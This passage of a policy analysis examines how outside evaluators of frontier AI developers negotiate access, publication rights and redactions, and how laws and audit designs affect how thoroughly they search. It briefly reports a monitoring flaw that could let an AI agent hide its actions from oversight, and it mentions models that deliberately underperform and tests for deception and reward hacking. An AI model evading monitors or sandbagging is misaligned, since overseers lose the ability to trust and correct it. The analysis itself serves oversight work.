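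METR's record suggests that this pressure is not overwhelming. It published several significant criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports and continued to receive access afterwards, including for an unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR may be willing to publish criticism partly because its donors expect it. Published criticism is evidence about an evaluator's reporting, but it does not show which tests the evaluator decided not to run or which requests for access it thought too awkward to make.

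Evaluators, especially those working inside the company, also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account that former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will volunteer less information, so an evaluator may miss a problem that someone inside the company already knows about, no matter how the evaluator is funded.

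## Who decides what evaluators publish once a problem has been fixed?

An evaluator without legal power can't block a release, so its bargaining power comes mostly from the right to publish what it finds. Customers, investors, lawmakers and the developer's own staff may react badly to the findings, so the developer has reason to fix a problem before the report appears or to limit what goes into it. METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

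### What silence is worth to each side

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report of an unfixed problem would cost a developer 15 in lost business and goodwill, and a report of a fixed problem would cost it 4. The developer would spend up to 11 on a fix. If the evaluator promised to say nothing once the problem was fixed, the developer would spend up to 15. But if the contract already let the developer block publication, it could avoid the loss without fixing the problem, so it would have no reputational reason to spend anything on a fix.

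An evaluator might get a developer to strengthen a safeguard by offering not to publish a finding, but only if the evaluator is still free to publish when it makes the finding. If the developer secured a veto over publication before testing started, it has no reason to offer a stronger safeguard in return for silence.

Agreeing not to publish can also make an evaluator search less thoroughly. In case C of the earlier illustration, a finding triggered a safeguard that removed 80% of the harm, and the evaluator searched with a thoroughness of 0.4. If publishing the finding also earned the evaluator credit worth 40, its thoroughness would rise to 0.6, and expected harm would fall from 13.6 to 10.4. An evaluator that always traded publication for a fix would lose that credit, and its thoroughness would return to 0.4. The trade could still be worthwhile if publicity made developers defensive and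 less willing to fix problems. With these numbers, the public is better off with publication as long as developers still fix at least 78% of the problems that evaluators report.

This comparison leaves out everyone else who could use the finding. Another developer's model may have the same flaw, and customers may want to know how long they were exposed to it.

### Has anyone made such a trade?

In every confidentiality agreement, the evaluator accepts some limits on what it can disclose in return for access, and both sides sign before the evaluator has found anything. There is no publicly documented case of a developer offering a fix, or further access, in return for silence about something the evaluator had already found. Such a deal would probably be confidential, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

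Evaluators have acknowledged restraining themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the attack on Hugging Face, states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that a wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting.

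That is a concern about future access, both their own and others'. It shows that an evaluator can soften a report without anyone proposing a bargain, which makes the effect of dependence hard to detect from outside. It is not evidence that OpenAI asked for gentler treatment or offered anything in return.

METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring systems in July and August 2026 looks more like a trade, because OpenAI patched the flaws and the public saw little detail. The two evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. An innocent explanation is that a detailed description might have helped attackers or future agents,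 since one flaw could have let an AI agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. Nothing on record links the patches to the limits on publication. The evaluators said publicly that they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### From prior approval to editorial control

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under one agreement, a tester may publish its work only if the use is non-commercial, the work reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI has approved the publication in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and anything the tester created by using that model. OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and listed reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that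 it had cleared. But the excerpt does not commit OpenAI to approving a report that is accurate and reveals no confidential information.

Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so a tester might need permission even to explain why it had not published. A further, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial results from generally available versions of OpenAI's technology without approval, and ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time to hold back a finding about a frontier model, given that OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in 13 months.

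When findings stay confidential until a model is released, a developer that withholds a model because of a finding also keeps that finding from the public. The evaluator can therefore get public credit only for problems that didn't stop a release. This gives an evaluator motivated by reputation less reason to look for the most serious problems than for those a developer can fix before launch.

An evaluator without permission to publish has to rely on the developer's own account. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant" (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). That wording leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

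Under the terms METR negotiated for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report and then decided which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose. According to METR (2026), though, the companies "had no editorial control" over the public version. METR also designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of tying it to product launches, so a launch date need not force it to choose between publishing on time and disputing a redaction.

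The next set of negotiations began after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have editorial independence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One of these people said Anthropic's position with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

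Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The monitoring review that summer was evidently an exception.

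The companies' main worry was that embedded staff might carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposal under discussion would have prevented an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but the evaluator would depend more on a single developer and so have more to lose from an unwelcome report.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they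 may challenge publicly. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and much deeper access.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR concludes about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they are justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has also encouraged employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

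Anthropic placed SecureBio in the first tier, with the task of checking the part of its August 2026 risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Some probation is reasonable for an organisation that will handle secrets, but it also means that an evaluator has to earn the right to publish freely from the company it is criticising. SecureBio's policy of not letting developers cut unfavourable results offers little protection if the developer can refuse permission to publish the report at all.

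### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. Transluce published the main terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

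Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If it found a serious problem in a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, the public would not hear about the problem from Transluce while the model stayed inside the company. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

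Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, though Transluce can also approach the committee directly. Its announcement gives no deadline for settling disputes. A three-week dispute over access would take up half of a six-week assessment. Transluce will at least report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

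Apollo's pilot is longer, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months and two public reports at the end. Under the terms quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers its freedom to describe its working conditions and their limits essential to the deal.

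A separate rule covers conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check. Apollo can publish this if it can establish it independently, for example from internal records, or if OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation", as the agreement calls it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over the information that outsiders have most trouble finding for themselves.

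The table compares the main publication terms.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether to publish | What the developer can keep out | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI contract excerpts, November 2025 | OpenAI, through written approval | Confidential information, including outputs of unreleased models | In one excerpt, the contract's terms are confidential; in another, most duties end after two years |
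| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | METR | Non-public evidence the developer has not cleared | Each developer also receives a private report |
| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | The evaluators, but only a broad summary | Sensitive information | The evaluators cannot independently disclose redactions |
| Anthropic, first tier, October 2026 | Anthropic, through approval | Anything, by withholding approval | Anthropic may widen the evaluator's rights later |
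| Anthropic, third tier (METR), October 2026 | METR | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | METR can challenge redactions publicly |
| OpenAI pilot, Apollo, November 2026 | Apollo | Confidential information, and employees' statements that nobody has confirmed | Apollo can explain redactions and refused attestations |
| OpenAI pilot, Transluce, November 2026 | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | The full report goes to a board committee |

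Under a different kind of arrangement, Goodfire's researchers will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

The most important change across these arrangements since 2025 is that some evaluators can now tell readers that something is missing. A reader who knows that OpenAI removed the evidence for a claim can trust the claim less, but can't make that adjustment if the redaction is secret.

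### Does the pilot fall short of what OpenAI promised?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September 2026. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

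Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices and the projects are worthwhile, but he objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than what METR had proposed, and even good publication rights don't help with questions an evaluator isn't allowed to investigate.

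OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The critics wrote in November, before Transluce's pilot was due to start, so they could judge the terms but not how OpenAI applied them. Developers can offer considerably more, as Anthropic did in its agreement with METR.

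### The dismissals at OpenAI

The rules on talking to employees drew more scrutiny because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post that appears in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but had not specified what he had said or when. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

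Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The three dismissed employees also published a letter saying that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the dismissals would discourage former colleagues from speaking openly.

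OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the letter described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

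The public record does not show who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot properly publish, and the researchers cannot rebut an accusation whose details they say they never received. Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back completely. METR was one of the four organisations in the November pilot, though with a narrower scope than it wanted.

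Whichever account is true, an evaluator whose contacts have become wary has less to publish, even if its contract gives it complete editorial control.

### Deadlines in software security

People who look for flaws in software have long faced the same choice between publishing and waiting for a fix. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software (the vendor), which gets a limited time to prepare a patch before the details become public. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports from finders to vendors, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, normally allows 90. Both groups generally publish even if the vendor misses the deadline.

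A publication deadline leaves the vendor and the finder little to negotiate. The vendor can delay publication for a while but can't prevent it, and the finder doesn't have to decide each time whether a promised fix is good enough to justify staying silent. The deadline also makes the threat to publish more credible, because a finder that makes an exception for one vendor will have a harder time refusing the next.

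In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For illustration, if a vendor patched flaws at a steady rate of about 10% a week, half would be patched after about seven weeks. At two and a half times that rate, half would be patched in less than three weeks. They also found that vendors responded faster to more severe flaws.

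These data are observational, and flaws that become public early may differ from those that stay private in ways the researchers could not fully control for. Disclosure also tells attackers about a flaw, so a faster patch does not always mean less harm. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled this trade-off in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a vendor typically releases a patch later than would be best for society, and a shorter period of secrecy can push it to act sooner. A longer period does not always produce a better patch.

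AI evaluators would find it harder than security researchers to set a publication deadline. A security researcher can often buy the software and test it without the vendor's help, but an evaluator usually has to sign a confidentiality agreement to get access to an unreleased model. The evaluator would therefore have to negotiate the deadline into the contract before testing began, when it would have no finding to bargain with. A developer may also be unable to patch a dangerous capability completely, and a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon might never be safe to publish.

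An evaluator can still disclose that a problem exists without explaining how to exploit it. In 2025 Project Zero began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affected and when the deadline would expire, without technical details. An AI evaluator could similarly agree in advance that after a set period, such as 60 days, it may disclose that it found a serious problem, what kind of harm the problem concerns, and whether anyone has verified the fix. The evaluator would then keep some of the credit for the finding, and so some of its incentive to search. However, Arora and colleagues studied how quickly vendors respond, not how hard researchers look, so their results support using deadlines to speed up fixes but don't directly support using them to make searches more thorough.

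### Conclusions that readers cannot check

Even an evaluator with full control over its text may have to ask readers to take its word. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes assessments that draw on a developer's private evidence from those that use only facts the reader already has or is allowed to know. He calls the first kind "evidence-laundering", although he doesn't mean it as criticism. He applies the term when a conclusion depends on facts that the report leaves out, as when an evaluator uses private facts to conclude that things look fine. The term doesn't cover reporting a plain fact that readers can't verify, such as a test score.

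METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have involved material that was not public. METR (2025) could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist. For its 2026 review of the section on automated research, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that METR tried to mark the places where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

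Private evidence can make an assessment far more accurate, since most of what matters about a developer's internal safety is not public. But it also makes a careless evaluator harder to catch. Another researcher can notice that the evaluator ignored an obvious test if the report includes the facts, but otherwise readers see only the conclusion, and a superficial review may look the same as a thorough one. Shlegeris expects that outsiders should generate only a fairly small share of the relevant facts while the company reports the rest, so the terms on which evaluators can disclose a developer's evidence will matter a great deal.

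A report that lets readers rank companies creates a similar difficulty, because it puts more pressure on the worst ones but makes sharing private information riskier for all of them. Shlegeris says the *Frontier Risk Report* is deliberately very hard to use for comparisons.

He also asks what an evaluator should do when a developer refuses access. If the evaluator bases the score on its best guess, a developer whose record is worse than that guess gains by staying silent. If it gives a bad score for silence, the score may be wrong, and the developer can tell its staff that the evaluator doesn't know what happens inside the company. Shlegeris reports that this happened to AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies on safety. It scored Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

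An evaluator doesn't need a special penalty for silence if developers lose nothing by disclosing and the evaluator draws the right conclusion when they don't. Suppose three developers deserve safety scores of 80, 50 and 20, and each knows its own. The developer that deserves 80 discloses. The evaluator's best guess for the other two is then 35, so the developer that deserves 50 discloses as well. The evaluator can then infer the last developer's score from its silence.

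Now suppose that disclosure exposes trade secrets, which harms each developer as much as losing 20 points would. The best developer still discloses, since 60 is better than 35. The middle one stays silent, since disclosing would leave it with 30 instead of 35. The evaluator's guess is right on average, but too low for the middle developer and too high for the worst. If the evaluator scored all silence as zero, the middle developer would disclose. But a developer with a strong security reason for refusing would also get zero, a score that nobody who knew the facts could take seriously.

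## Which rules and audit designs keep the search thorough?

Evaluators get most of their rights from contracts they negotiated with the developers they examine. A law can give them rights they do not have to bargain for. By late 2026, lawmakers had written detailed rules about auditors' pay and conflicts of interest but almost nothing about negotiated remedies.

### What the rules require

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Two California laws followed on 9 September. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations, and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards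 for them. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act does not either, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Two other sets of rules are voluntary. Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

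| Rule | Who chooses and pays the auditor or evaluator | What the report covers | Problems fixed before the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer, but pay cannot depend on the results | Compliance, material deviations and internal controls; the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | No specific rule |
| California SB 813 | A developer may hire and pay a designated verifier, but pay cannot depend on the results | Verifiers report yearly on their methods and funding, with no duty to include findings | No specific rule |
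| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | No rule on who chooses; the auditor may accept a reasonable fee | Results, deficiencies, possible remedies and gaps in access; the report goes to the audited party | No specific rule, but the report covers each deficiency "identified in the audit" |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No audit report | Does not arise |
| EU code of practice | The developer appoints the evaluator | The developer sends its results, and any outside reports available, to the EU's AI Office | No specific rule |
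| White House Accord | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule |

None of the three state laws on auditing mentions remedies negotiated between an auditor and a developer. In Illinois, the auditor has to describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, explain it and recommend improvements. Read literally, this includes a deviation that the developer corrected midyear. But the auditor also has to judge whether the developer "has substantially complied". An auditor that wanted to keep its client could decide that a corrected deviation was no longer material. Auditors will not face that choice until 2028.

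The Illinois audit checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework and met the law's reporting duties. It does not include a search for dangerous capabilities. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law lets the developer decide how long those assessments last and what access they involve. A developer that promised a short outside test could therefore pass the audit by arranging one.

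An Illinois auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer may redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security, but it has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. State officials receive the redacted copy.

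AB 1405 comes closer to requiring a record of fixed problems. It covers every deficiency the auditor identified and makes no exception in the report for those the audited party has since repaired. The public may never see that report, but the auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, so a state investigator could later find out what the auditor knew.

The same law bars auditors from evaluating a control that they materially designed or implemented for the audited party. An evaluator that helped a developer build a filter during negotiations could not later audit it. Recommending a filter presumably would not disqualify the evaluator, since the law directs auditors to describe measures that would address each deficiency.

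An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved body had certified their model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The version that became law makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. If a certificate had guaranteed legal protection, a lenient verifier would have been very valuable to developers.

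The EU code's guideline of 20 business days is more directly relevant to thoroughness than anything in the state laws. But the code lets developers skip outside evaluation in some cases, such as when a model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed. And an evaluator with 20 days could still agree to spend most of them testing a safeguard.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of outside review. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their safety frameworks, and could pay for the work themselves. Licensed verifiers would assess whether very large developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A developer would count as very large if, over three years,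 it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to explain how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had carried it out. The government would revoke the licence if models the verifier had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to implement.

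Suppose a verifier finds that a model can help with cyberattacks, and the developer responds by promising to monitor users. The verifier cannot use this defence if it leaves the problem out of its report and the monitoring later fails, or if it reports the problem but recommends monitoring that was never going to be adequate. It therefore has a reason to record problems that the developer has already fixed, and to reject weak fixes.

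This resembles Bova and colleagues' proposal to withhold pay from auditors who are found to have missed a problem. It has the same weakness, because a filter can keep a missed problem hidden. Verifiers might also protect themselves by listing every conceivable flaw and recommending an expensive remedy for each, which would make the serious findings harder to spot.

The bill was far from becoming law. Its lead sponsors were Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues thought the direction of AI policy was still unclear (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the bill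 has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill could also displace existing state laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A verifier's recommendation would carry more weight if an official could act on it at that stage.

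### How much an audit can assure

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because "audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of questions to years of monitoring. The AALs describe how much confidence an audit of a whole company can give, whereas the access levels in the first section (AL1 to AL3) describe only what an evaluator is given to test a model. The cost figures are rough estimates.

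| Level | Duration | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Putting questions to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal information | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper model access, test logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Cooling-off periods between jobs, several sources of income, disclosed contract terms | About $1 million or more |
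| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' internal states, and authority to examine any process or decision | Stricter financial disclosure; someone other than the developer pays | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

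An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on the developer's claims about what it cannot test, and may miss capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests, looks for models that deliberately underperform, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers get. That last check would catch a developer that weakened a safeguard after agreeing to it.

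*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible, but suggests that heavy investment might make them possible in 2027. Developers could therefore still pay their auditors at both levels that were practical in 2026. The paper acknowledges that banning fees tied to results is not enough to make such auditors independent.

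The levels describe how deeply an auditor looks, but not when the auditor and developer may discuss a remedy. The paper expects audits to be collaborative and to let developers fix problems before publication, which is one reason most of its example conclusions are favourable. A reader of such an audit report could mistake a repaired system for one that never had the problem.

Two of its other proposals would help. Under the first, an auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion if a developer refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors do, and there would be a fair process for settling disputes. Under the second, each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, including the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse when they change. If a model passed only because it had a filter, removing the filter would trigger a new assessment.

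### Protecting the search from an early offer

An evaluator and a developer could fix and fund a test plan before they discuss any safeguard. This would prevent the drop in search that we would expect in case B of the earlier illustration, where a safeguard is already in place. In Franzoni's model, too, an enforcer gains from being able to commit to investigating, but it cannot make that promise credible on its own. An evaluator could make it credible with a contract that guarantees a minimum number of search days, paid for in advance, whatever safeguards the developer offers. Support for this design comes from theoretical models, since no one appears to have compared AI evaluations with and without such a plan.

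The illustration also shows that the plan could cost more than the harm it averts. In case B, the evaluator chose a thoroughness of 0.1 because the safeguard removed 80% of the harm. Forcing thoroughness back up to 0.5 would avert another 1.6 units of expected harm but add 4.8 to the cost of searching. The extra search would be worth the money if the safeguard actually removed less than 40% of the harm. At 30%, for example, it would avert 5.6 units.

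A fixed plan mainly protects against overrating the safeguard. It is more useful when a finding would also help with harms the safeguard does not cover, such as theft of the model, or would warn other developers. The plan should set the number of testing days but leave the choice of tests open so evaluators can follow up unexpected results. It need not delay protection for the public, because the developer can still install a filter at any time.

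An evaluator could also have one team search for capabilities and another negotiate remedies. The searchers would be less reluctant to report another problem because they had not negotiated a fix, and they might not need to know what the developer had offered.

The evidence for this is indirect. At the credit-rating agency described earlier, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the one that handled new business. In mergers, companies use "clean teams" to keep people who see confidential information away from decisions it could distort. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using such teams to protect developers' secrets, and separating the people who search for flaws from those who negotiate safeguards might protect the search. But both teams would still work for an organisation that could lose its access. The negotiators would also need enough technical knowledge to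 recognise a poor safeguard, and a nonprofit with only two virologists cannot easily divide them.

### Recording results and publishing remedies

An evaluator may get little credit for a finding that a safeguard makes irrelevant to the release. A rule requiring evaluators to record every capability result would restore some of that credit. In the illustration, credit worth 40 raised thoroughness in case B from 0.1 to 0.3. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent included SecureBio's unwelcome finding even though the safeguards were already in place, which shows that publishing such results is practical.

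The record should also cover failed searches and state what access the evaluator had, how many days it spent and which elicitation methods it tried. AB 1405 already requires auditors to report material gaps in their evidence and access, but only in audits of the controls developers need to comply with state law.

Publishing everything could help attackers, particularly in biology. The evaluator could instead publish only the capability's type and severity, and give the full result to a government body that can keep it secret. Publication would also embarrass the developer over a problem it had already dealt with, which might make it less willing to grant access next time. That risk to the evaluator could cancel part of the benefit of publishing.

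A published schedule of remedies addresses a different problem, an evaluator's uncertainty about whether a finding will change anything. It would state in advance which safeguards each level of capability requires. In case D2, where a safeguard follows 90% of findings, guaranteeing one after every finding would raise thoroughness from 0.36 to 0.4.

Developers' safety frameworks are partly schedules of this kind, but the developers write them and can change them. Like an announced antitrust policy, a schedule would be credible only if an outsider could hold the developer to it.

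A precise schedule would also help a developer adjust its model to score just below a threshold. Publishing the remedies while keeping the test questions secret would reduce this risk. Someone would still have to update the schedule regularly, because a filter that is adequate for one generation of models may not be adequate for the next.

### Checking the fix and the evaluator

Reserving time to retest fixes makes findings more valuable, and in the illustration it could double thoroughness. Fixes do sometimes go unverified, as happened with repairs at OpenAI in 2026.

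The time needed depends on how rare a failure the evaluator wants to catch. If a repaired model still misbehaves in 20% of attempts, 14 independent attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. At 5% it takes 59 attempts, and at 1% it takes 299. Automated tests can run hundreds of attempts quickly, but human experts who test through long conversations cannot, so a reserve of a day or two will be enough for some fixes and much too short for others.

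Random back-checks guard against evaluators who do little work or report it inaccurately. Real-world evidence supports them better than the other designs, although the Gujarat reform combined them with other changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a cheaper check on developers, in which auditors inspect a random sample of logs to see whether the company has withheld or altered anything.

A back-check can also give a rough estimate of thoroughness. Suppose one team finds eight problems in a model and a second team, working independently, finds six, four of which the first team also found. The first team caught four of the second team's six, which suggests it finds about two-thirds of the problems. On that estimate, the model has twelve problems, and the two teams together have found ten. The method assumes that every problem is equally easy to find. If both teams miss the same hard-to-find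 problems, the method overstates their thoroughness.

Repeating one in five AAL-1 audits at full depth would add an estimated $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost of an audit. The second team would need the same access as the first, so the developer would have to share its secrets with more people.

### Rewards and rival evaluators

Paying evaluators for findings would give them more reason to search behind a safeguard. In case B, a reward of 80 per finding would bring thoroughness back to 0.5. But simple bounties eventually stopped working in Bova and colleagues' model. Such bounties also encourage evaluators to report doubtful results.

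The new laws also limit this option. Illinois forbids a developer from making any part of an auditor's pay depend on the audit's results. The rule is presumably meant to stop developers from rewarding favorable findings, but it also stops them from rewarding an auditor for finding a problem. A foundation or government might still be able to pay a bounty in Illinois. California's criteria for designated verifiers look stricter, because they bar the verifier from accepting such terms without specifying who must be offering them.

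These rules might even raise doubts about the Gujarat payment scheme, which paid auditors more when their readings agreed with the back-checks. That scheme rewarded accuracy whether the findings were good or bad, so it should be compatible with the purpose of the laws. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by explicitly allowing higher pay for accuracy.

Rewards can go instead to employees, who may know about a capability that an outside search would miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes bounties at AAL-4 for people who report computing power that a company has not accounted for. Illinois offers no bounty, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the state requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and give employees monthly updates on their reports.

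Using several evaluators in parallel makes the result depend less on any one of them. It also gives each a reason to search less thoroughly, since another may catch what it misses. Suppose two evaluators search for the same capability in case A, where a finding stops release, and each chooses its effort knowing the other is searching too. Each then chooses a thoroughness of one-third, compared with one-half for a single evaluator. If they search independently, their combined chance of detection is about 56%, and expected harm falls from 10 to 8.9.

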